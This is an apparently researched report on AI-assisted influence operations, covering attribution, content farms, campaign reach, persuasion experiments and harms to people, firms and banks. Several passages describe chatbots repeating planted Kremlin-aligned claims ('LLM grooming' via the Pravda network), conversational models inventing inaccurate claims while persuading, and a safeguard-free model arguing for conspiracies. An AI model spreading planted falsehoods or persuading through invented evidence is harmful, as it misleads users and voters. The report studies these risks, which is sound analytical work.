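| AI supplier | The requests and the account that sent them | Knowing who paid, or what happened after publication |
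| Social media platform | Login details, posting times and links between accounts | Knowing who wrote the posts or ordered them |
| Person who shares | The post itself | Knowing that there was a campaign |

Anthropic said that the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri sold access to the Malaysian platform. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. Its fake X accounts went through a warm-up period to look real before they joined a campaign, and the software regularly renewed their cookies and internet addresses to make X less likely to link them. The operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil-society groups.

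The platform was presented as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but its own documentation called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". A client could therefore say they had bought protection against fake accounts. Anthropic did not name a client. The request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account does not show that his office wanted them, because a supporter, a party official or a salesman preparing a demonstration could have made it.

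Anthropic reported that the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but said it found no evidence of success. Denials followed within days. According to Haizan (2026), in *Laporan Anthropic*, the regulator said that it had no part in any such activity and that the work lay outside its mandate. Both accounts can be true, since the operator could have pursued the contract without the regulator's involvement. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company said it was not involved in the operation, did not know about it and had not approved it. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports a different defence from the Turkish company named in the accusation, that the names were merely similar.

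If the names are merely similar, as the company says, Anthropic has accused the wrong company. If the company did not know about or approve the operation, one of its employees or customers could still have run it. The denials could also be false. Anthropic wrote of "clear links" to the company and published technical indicators such as domains and server addresses, but it did not explain what connected these to the company's management. Outsiders therefore have to decide whether to believe an AI supplier that has seen the requests or a company with an obvious reason to deny them. The supplier is more credible, but its account is difficult to check.

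An operator can divide the work further by using several AI suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russia-origin operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that also tried to use other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. A company that sees only a request for a video of a busy street has little reason to suspect anything.

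Suppliers can recover some of this lost information by talking to each other. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about users returning to its service after a ban. The Kenyan user had also run the same workflow, with the same template, for retail brands under a marketing name. A contractor need not share a client's aims, so this user's opinion of the energy minister, if they had one, would be a poor guide to who ordered the work.

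### Falsehoods without a campaign

Some false stories have no client. Content farms publish large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising income, and their owners care whether a story is true only if that affects the number of views. If advertising pays $2 per thousand views, then at the costs estimated earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, an unchecked article earns back its cost after eight views and a checked one after about 260. A site owner with thousands of little-read articles would lose money by checking them.

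By October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified more than 2,000 websites in 16 languages that published AI-generated news with little human oversight. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers and others, so it benefits from concern about such sites. Its count also does not show how many of the articles were false, or whether each site's owner wanted money, political influence or both.

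The motive is clearer in a case the BBC investigated in August 2025. AI-generated pictures of invented Holocaust victims were spreading on Facebook, and the BBC traced many of the accounts posting them to content creators in Pakistan trying to profit from Meta's payments for popular posts. One account displayed screenshots claiming $20,000 in earnings from social media. The pictures were disinformation because the creators meant to deceive people. However, the creators do not appear to have wanted to change anyone's view of the Holocaust, which makes it harder to call their work an influence operation.

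People who share these stories in good faith remove more of the evidence of where they began. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, dating from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had shared about 75% of the links without opening them. Not clicking is only a rough sign of good faith, since a paid propagandist need not open a link either. But the finding suggests that many people who pass on a false headline have never seen the site that published it and could not say who runs it. Screenshots make the source even harder to trace because they usually contain no link.

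A chatbot can also produce a falsehood that no person wrote. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The companies have since replaced the models, so today's rates may be quite different. A wrong answer may appear on only one person's screen, leaving nothing published for anyone else to find. Propagandists also plant claims for chatbots to repeat, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell a planted claim from an ordinary mistake.

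If a campaign means an organised attempt to sway opinion, then a thousand chatbot errors are not a campaign, and neither are a thousand sincere shares. Content farms are disputed because they are organised and often deceptive, but may only want advertising income. A false story about a bank does the same harm to a reader who believes it whatever the author's motive, which is a reason to count farms when measuring harm. It is a weaker reason to treat them as political operations, since doing so inflates the number of campaigns and encourages people to look for a foreign government behind a business.

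The distinction also matters in practice because a farm's owner would probably stop publishing if the advertising income ended, whereas a sponsored operation could continue at a loss. Investigators can seldom test this, however.

LKM Company's network of fake news sites shows how hard it can be to tell a political influence campaign from a commercial publishing business. Anthropic had some good evidence that the French agency was selling influence. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, and their articles on Congo typically supported the Congolese government. But only 318 of the 8,913 known articles, fewer than 4%, focused on Congo. Anthropic also found that the agency had designed its articles to raise the sites' search engine rankings, with three or four internal links in each, as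 a business that wanted to sell advertising or links would also do. The remaining articles could have served other political clients, built up the sites' standing for later use, attracted traffic, or done all three.

### What open-weight models change

Most of what outsiders know about Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines and the Malaysian platform comes from AI companies' records. Linvill told NPR that Dark Clark's operators had used AI to save work, and that this had helped get them caught. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese operation, in which accounts generated short comments in English and long news articles in Spanish. The comments appeared on X and the articles on Latin American news sites, some of them as sponsored content. In Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo says his team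 could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing the operators' use of AI.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company receives their requests, in which operators often describe their aims, audience and employer. No company holds an account linked to a phone number, payment or login location, and none can ban the user or warn its competitors. A downloaded model also needs no subscription, so it leaves no invoices like the ones showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The investigative group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found those invoices, Lautman reports.

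Hosted models don't guarantee a useful record. Operators have reached Claude through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services that hide their internet address. Some users of open-weight models also leave a record, because they rent computing power or pay a hosting company to run the model. Whether that company keeps or reviews their requests depends on its policies.

Open-weight models also don't hide the rest of a campaign. If Dark Clark's operators had used one, they would still have had to pay researchers, email schools and get articles published. Reporters could have found any of these activities, but they would not have had the internal reports that tied the school events, the research centre and the fake leaks to the same people.

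The public record is biased because AI companies can report only on the operators who used their services. Operators who run their own models will rarely, if ever, appear in those reports, however many there are.

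## How far campaigns reach and whether they persuade

Public debate about AI propaganda often confuses three quantities: how much a campaign produces, how many real people see it, and how much it changes what they believe or do. A headline about a million fake posts covers only the first. AI has made production very cheap, but that does not mean the audience has grown or that anyone has changed their mind.

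Suppose the people behind the invented bank story publish 10,000 posts, and the platforms' counters show 500,000 views. If the campaign's own accounts made 300,000 of those views, real people made 200,000. If each person saw the story four times, it reached 50,000 people. If half of them scrolled past, 25,000 read it, and if 2% of those readers came to distrust the bank, the campaign persuaded 500 people. An outside investigator would normally know only the number of posts and the number of views on the counters.

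### What each measure misses

A campaign's output is easier to measure than its reach or persuasiveness. An AI company can count what its model wrote, and a researcher can count what appears on known websites, but the two totals may differ widely. Anthropic knew of at least 300 false stories from the Bangladeshi operation but could not identify the channels that published the full output. A company also cannot count text that an operator got from a competitor's model.

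The usual measures of reach are views, likes, shares and followers, and operators can fake all of them. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review posted a TikTok video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. The video showed 199 comments, but the operators had generated 220 for it with ChatGPT, so most of the visible comments were probably their own. Follower counts can mislead too. Another Chinese operation's main X account had 17,000 followers, but somebody had opened it in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then stopped until 2024. The operators had probably taken over an account whose followers had joined for different content.

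View counts also miss real people who hear a story offline, such as on the radio or from a relative.

A campaign's effects are the hardest thing to measure, because researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, compared survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the troll farm's posts that could have appeared in their feeds in 2016. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and strong Republicans were the most exposed. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. A survey of this size could have missed a small effect, and the study covered only Twitter.

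### Reach across the companies' cases

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. The table collects 22 ratings from reports published between June 2025 and October 2026. The reports include OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), on operations from Russia, China and elsewhere; *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026); and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), on the International Burke Institute. The institute's rating comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and Dark Clark's comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

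| Report | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Storm-2035 | High Five, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite, Uncle Spam | Sneer Review | – | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | – | Stop News, Nine-emdash Line | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | – | – | Fish Food | Trolling Stone, No Bell | – |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | – | – | International Burke Institute | – | – |
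| Anthropic, September 2026 | Kenya | LKM Company, Malaysia, Iranian opposition | Iranian state bodies, Bangladesh, United Arab Emirates | Central African Republic | – |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | – | – | – | – | Dark Clark |

Twelve of the 22 campaigns stayed in the two lowest categories, and none reached Category Six. Some of the ratings are uncertain. OpenAI put Sneer Review in Category Three only by assuming that its likes and views were real. In 2024 it had put Stop News in Category Three because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It lowered that rating after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had probably used technical flaws to add articles to the sites without their owners' knowledge.

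The highest ratings have risen since May 2024. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed that month scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise is weak evidence that AI has made campaigns more effective, because the cases differ in much more than their use of AI. Dark Clark has the highest rating of all, but Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see Dark Clark's operators using the models to create campaign content. The Polish reaction to the school event in Peru may explain the rating, because amplification by a politician is enough for Category Five.

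### Why most campaigns stay small

OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment in Fish Food, an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar. One user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all six at the same time, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI-written text. Six tweets are a small sample, and followers can be fake, but other cases show the same pattern.

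A Chinese user whom OpenAI linked to law enforcement recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The same user described a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The most popular of the campaign's videos that OpenAI's investigators found on YouTube had four views. The user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

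New accounts have no followers, so operators often have their accounts reply to one another, which adds comments but doesn't bring in an audience. Others post under popular content, where their comments are hard to notice among the rest. High Five, an operation run by a Philippine marketing company, tried to dominate the comments under a news post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN. It wrote several hundred comments, but the post received about 23,000. Tweets from Storm-2035, a likely Iranian operation, typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes.

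Campaigns reached more people when they used an outlet that already had an audience. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, including by FM radio, satellite and shortwave radio, and global television. In the Central African Republic, Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the operator's scripts daily. The Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017, and it already had listeners before Claude wrote any of the scripts. One of the Russian state-media employees whom Anthropic banned wrote captions and voiceovers for live television, and at least one piece went on air. Not all state-media content reached many people, though. Anthropic matched another Claude text to a Telegram post from the Sputnik Moldova network that had only about 2,000 views.

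The reach of these broadcasters is weak evidence of what AI added. RT already had its viewers, and without AI an employee would have written something for the same slot. Claude saved the employee time, which may have let RT produce more propaganda or produce it faster.

Operators without a broadcaster can try to reach a wider audience by placing articles on news sites. No Bell, a probable Russian operation, published articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. Trolling Stone promoted the cause of Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult in Argentina, and got some articles onto regional Argentine news sites. Both operations rated Category Four because of these placements, even though No Bell's largest Facebook page had about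 3,000 followers and Trolling Stone's pages typically had a few hundred.

All of these ratings describe campaigns that an AI company caught, which biases the record in both directions. An early ban may stop a campaign that would have grown, so the ratings can understate how far it might have reached. But companies choose the most notable cases to publish, so dull failures may never be reported. Anthropic also says that it cannot observe an operation directly once it goes live, and relies on public research and other platforms' data from then on.

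The campaign against Takaichi shows how easily a campaign could escape notice. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but later that month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. OpenAI learned from the report that the campaign had gone ahead without its models. If the user had edited the report without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request.

### What experiments find about persuasion

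Experiments give the clearest evidence on persuasion. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and have only one group read the propaganda, so they can attribute the average difference in the groups' later answers to the reading.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda with AI-written versions in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same points. In a survey of 8,221 Americans, agreement with an article's main claim was 24.4% without reading either version, 43.5% after reading GPT-3's and 47.4% after reading the original. An increase of 19 percentage points from one AI-written article is large, but many participants probably had no firm view on these claims beforehand, and they answered immediately after reading.

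Video may be less of an advantage in persuasion than people expect. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans either political videos or written versions of them. People were more inclined to believe the events had really happened when they saw them on video, but video changed attitudes only slightly more than text did. The videos were not deepfakes, so the study doesn't establish how well a fabricated video persuades.

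Conversation with an AI model seems to persuade people more than a fixed text does. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked to a model that argued for one side. These conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message of about 200 words written by the same model.

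The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by an average of 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. These points measure how much people's agreement changed, not the percentage who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 36 still disagrees, but less firmly. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

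Personalising arguments made them more persuasive by less than a point on average. Telling the models to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked better, as did training them further to persuade, but both made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of true claims that support its side and start inventing false ones, so this result does not show that falsehoods persuade better than truths.

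Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI argues for true and false claims more directly in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In the study, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did much the same. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new belief. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but this is of little use against propagandists, because they can leave that instruction out.

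Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

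### From paid participants to a feed

These participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and gave the model several minutes of attention. Someone scrolling through a feed gives a post a second or two and can leave at any time. If one in 200 of the people an operator approached agreed to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot, and each of them moved by 10 points, the average shift across everyone approached would be 0.05 points.

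Participants in these experiments also hear only one side before they answer, whereas voters soon hear the other side too. This may be one reason why real campaigns persuade so much less than messages tested in surveys. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on letters, calls, visits and other contact from American campaigns. Its best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

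*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. The researchers then simulated a campaign that also had to pay to attract its audience. They estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods, but added that traditional methods were still much easier to expand. A propagandist using chatbots might therefore run out of willing listeners before spending a large budget.

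A campaign might be more persuasive outside the laboratory. Participants in these chatbot studies generally knew that they were talking to AI, which a covert operator would hide. An experiment usually lasts one session, while a persona can stay in a group for months. The Iranian opposition network talked to a real activist's contacts in his name, so it reached people who already trusted him. Nobody has published a randomised test of that kind of deception over months, and one would be hard to run ethically.

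### Apparent majorities

Operators may not need a good argument if they can make an opinion look popular. People treat others' views as evidence, often sensibly, since a restaurant full of locals is probably better than an empty one. They may also keep quiet or go along with others to avoid standing out. Operators with a few hundred fake accounts can exploit both habits even if no single post is persuasive.

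In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although the right one was obvious. Some doubted their own judgment and others only wanted to fit in, so public agreement was a poor guide to what people believed.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote such a comment, and its final score was 25% higher on average. A single fake negative vote had no lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The experiment measured votes on comments, which take little effort to cast, and did not test whether readers changed their minds about politics.

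More recently, researchers have used AI agents in place of people. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, gave 200 agents opinions based on real Reddit users and had them discuss a topic for 50 rounds. They ran the discussions with and without 80 more agents that all argued against the initial majority. The extra agents raised the share opposing capitalism by 33.2 percentage points and the share opposing abortion by 12.5, but the share opposing feminism by only 0.5. In the abortion discussions, 5 or 20 coordinated agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. When all 80 left after 10 rounds, opinion largely returned to where it would have been without them. When they left after 30, more of the shift remained.

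He and colleagues suggest that opinion moved most where consensus was weak. That fits poorly with their own results, because without the extra agents 89.4% ended up in favour of capitalism and only 79.5% in favour of feminism. A more serious problem is that the audience consisted of language models, which may not follow a crowd as people do. The extra agents also argued their case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their numbers from the effect of their arguments. They made up more than a quarter of all participants, a share that an operator might reach in a small local group but hardly on a national platform.

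Fake majorities are therefore a more plausible threat in small communities, such as a savers' group with 60 active members, than across a country. They are also hard to study there, because the group may be private and its members may never learn that some of the others were fake.

### Planted websites and chatbots

A propaganda site can have few human readers and still reach people if a chatbot quotes it. When someone asks about recent news, a chatbot often searches the web and summarizes some of the results. An operator who publishes enough pages on an obscure claim may supply most of what the search finds. The pages might also enter the text that companies use to train later models. Researchers call this LLM grooming, and it is much harder to detect from outside.

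The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Some of the material it republishes is written by AI. An operation called Helgoland Bite used ChatGPT to write for a German Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers, and OpenAI found that a Pravda site regularly copied the channel's posts word for word.

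In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network 33% of the time. It asked each chatbot about 15 claims, once neutrally, once with a leading question and once as someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to the network's articles.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the conclusion that Russia had successfully manipulated chatbots. They collected 416 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. References appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed these references to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little besides propaganda. They also criticised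 NewsGuard for not publishing its prompts, and for including some that seemed designed to elicit false answers.

Both results can be right. NewsGuard started from claims the network was spreading and counted answers to hostile questions, so it measured how badly a chatbot could fail. It also has a commercial interest in concern about the problem. The academic team's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, but its sample was small and covered only a few topics. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Talking Points* (2025) also found that the wording of questions affected the answers. It put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, and 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions worded to elicit support for a pro-Russian claim.

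None of these audits estimated how often real users ask such questions or whether they believe the answers, and companies have since replaced the models tested. The data-void explanation is still useful because it predicts that the problem will recur in small languages, on local subjects and in the first hours after an event, before journalists have published anything. The invented bank story would meet at least two of these conditions.

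### The sceptics' argument

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier gave the best-known case against alarm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They considered whether generative AI might make misinformation worse by increasing its quantity, quality or personalisation, and thought fears about all three were overblown.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, so adding more changes little. Most people get most of their news from established outlets, and the minority who seek out false stories usually do so because the stories fit what they already believe. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Even if AI doubled the supply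 of false articles, the new ones would find readers only if people wanted them and a platform or outlet showed them.

Simon and his co-authors argued that better-quality misinformation would also add little, because crude versions already convinced people inclined to believe them. A real photograph with a false caption can deceive people without any AI. Honest publishers can use the same tools to improve their work. To personalise misinformation, a propagandist needs accurate data about each person and a way of reaching them. The tailored messages must then persuade better than generic ones, and the evidence that they do was thin.

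After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), arguing that the predicted wave of AI-driven manipulation had not had the effects many feared. They attributed this to how people form political opinions. Voters weigh messages against their interests, loyalties and past experience, and many sources compete for their attention. These obstacles remain even when AI makes messages cheaper to produce.

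The campaigns in the table mostly support the sceptics. Operators produced thousands of posts that almost nobody saw, and those who reached a larger audience did so through a radio station, a newspaper or an account with many followers. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding on personalisation also supports the sceptics.

Their argument is weaker where AI helps an operator get content distributed. AI helped the Iranian campaign Bogus Bylines write articles good enough for editors to accept. Quality mattered because the operators had to get past editors before reaching readers. Chatbots create another channel, which works even without demand for propaganda. Someone looking for accurate information about a bank may get a planted claim from a chatbot because nobody else has written on the subject.

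Exposure also varies between groups, which the low average does not show. False stories could make up 0.15% of a country's media diet and still dominate discussion among one bank's depositors for two days. The sceptics wrote mainly about elections and overall public opinion, where such a local effect would be barely noticeable, so their evidence does not rule it out.

Persuasion through conversation is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. The large experiments on it appeared after the original argument and found effects much larger than those of most political advertising. Sceptics can answer that the studies supplied the audience, which they consider the scarce part. That answer would be much weaker if operators could influence the assistants people already consult, or if a fake friend could hold someone's attention for months. An operator who advertises a chatbot to strangers still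 has to get them to talk to it.

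## How one campaign harms people, companies and governments

In June 2026, OpenAI described two operations, probably from China, whose targets included Chinese dissidents abroad, OpenAI itself and US government policy. OpenAI named the first Data Center Bandwagon, and the people behind it probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as ordinary Americans on X and posted comments and pictures that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Some of their material was accurate. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which power stations bid for payments to be available at peak times, and took the details from a regional newspaper. ChatGPT refused their request for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li.

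The second operation, Tech and Tariffs, criticised US tariffs and technology policy. Its operators wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but left out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. From late 2025, X accounts that OpenAI linked to this operation also claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI said the claims were entirely false. Its models had not written these posts, so it linked the accounts to the operation by their behaviour. They reposted Tech and Tariffs material, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other.

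OpenAI found no wider effect from either operation. Most of the Tech and Tariffs posts got little or no response, and no genuine account with a large audience repeated the claim about leaked data. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it was the target of that claim and it needs data centres, so it would gain if local opposition to them seemed to come from abroad. Its finding that the posts about data centres had no wider effect is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

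If the operations had succeeded, Li Ying would have faced more abuse, OpenAI might have lost customers, and officials would have faced more hostility to their policies. Even a failed campaign could harm residents who object to a data centre for their own reasons, because once the campaign is exposed, a developer can dismiss them as dupes of China.

### Private people and public figures

False accusations are the most direct way to harm a person. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* describes an invented story that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a sales employee fired. The Nigerian news site The Nation and other African outlets published it. The story defamed Zelenska, tied Cartier to a scandal that never happened, and suggested to foreign readers that Ukraine's leaders were wasting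 money during a war.

The Clemson researchers have since measured how much attention such stories get. Jackson and Hendrix report that the team tracked 11 fabricated stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed luxuries, including a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti. Each story contained a word, such as "yacht", that people had hardly ever used in connection with him. The researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained that word, before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for about 8% of the posts about him on average.

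This is good evidence that the stories changed what people talked about, because the share had been close to zero before, but it is weaker evidence that they damaged Zelenskyy's reputation. Counting words includes posts that debunk or mock a story, and someone who already despised him could repeat it without thinking any less of him. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, since politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they believe.

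The false accusation against James Talarico in October 2026 spread in a similar way but much faster. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), a new account with few followers posted two fake videos, and 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared them. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the two videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large accounts, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. Nobody has established how many of the viewers were real, lived in Texas or believed the accusation.

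A private person could suffer more from a much smaller audience. If a false story about a teacher reaches 30 parents at her school, she may lose her job, and she would have no press office to deny it. 857,000 strangers would probably forget her name. The Clemson method would not detect such a story, because it needs thousands of posts about someone before a change in their share is meaningful.

Impersonation harms both the person impersonated and the people deceived. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes fake videos in which celebrities appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Each celebrity might lose fans or work over a political view that somebody else wrote. The Iranian opposition network that wrote to an activist's contacts in his name could have done more harm, because those contacts might have told a stranger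 things they meant only for a friend.

People can also lose money by acting on false information, even when it isn't about them. Chatbots could make this more common. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Each gave 128 answers on contested topics, and about 70% of the answers repeated disputed or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin. The researchers chose subjects on which they expected the chatbots to do badly, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably far lower. They also did not test whether anyone acted on an answer. A person would lose money this way only if they asked about such a subject, received a false claim, believed it and made a costly decision because of it.

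### Companies and their customers

In the best-known case of a fake image affecting share prices, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter on the morning of 22 May 2023. One account that shared it looked like a Bloomberg news feed. The Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and rebounded once news emerged that the picture was a hoax.

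A $10,000 investment in a fund that followed the index would have fallen by $30 and recovered within minutes. Only people who sold during the dip lost money, and whoever bought their shares gained about as much. The damage to investors was therefore much smaller than the fall in the market's total value.

Even here, the evidence of cause is circumstantial. Snopes cites a 0.26% fall in the index four minutes after one prominent user tweeted the picture, but concludes only that the image "may have caused" the dip. The index moves by a few tenths of a percent on many mornings without any hoax. The timing and the quick rebound make the image the most likely explanation, and few cases of suspected harm have evidence this good. The New Arab's *Fake image Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* traces the earliest known tweet to an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. The picture's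 original source was unknown, so an investor who had sold at the bottom would still have had nobody to sue.

Banks are more exposed than most companies, because a bank can fail if enough customers act on a false rumour that it is failing. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so even a customer who doubts the rumour has reason to withdraw money before others do. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025) notes that depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours in 2023. Social media helped the panic spread, but the bank had real losses, so the collapse shows how fast customers can withdraw their money but is little evidence of what a false rumour can do.

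In the British study that the newspaper describes, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed UK bank customers AI-generated content suggesting that their money was unsafe. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% of the 500 participants said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. The researchers projected that 1,000 such advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw a total of £3.3 million, based on an average balance of £8,267. They also estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million.

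The answers show that the content worried people, but the projected sums are hard to believe. At the average balance, about 121 customers hold £1 million, so the advertising would cost roughly 8 pence for each account it emptied. The projection also relies on people doing what they said they would do in a survey. Moving an account takes more effort than answering "extremely likely", because it means choosing another bank, and many people would look for a second source first. If only one in 100 of the 405 people withdrew their balance, the total would be about £33,000.

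*Keep calm and bank on*, a survey experiment run after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, gives better evidence of how such worry spreads. Researchers told some households about the collapse and compared their answers with those of others. The informed households became more likely to say they would withdraw deposits, because they thought a bank failure was more likely and expected to lose more if it happened. The information was true, but a false report might well have the same effect if people believed it. Statements by political leaders mostly influenced their own voters, which suggests that a bank cannot rely on a minister to calm its customers.

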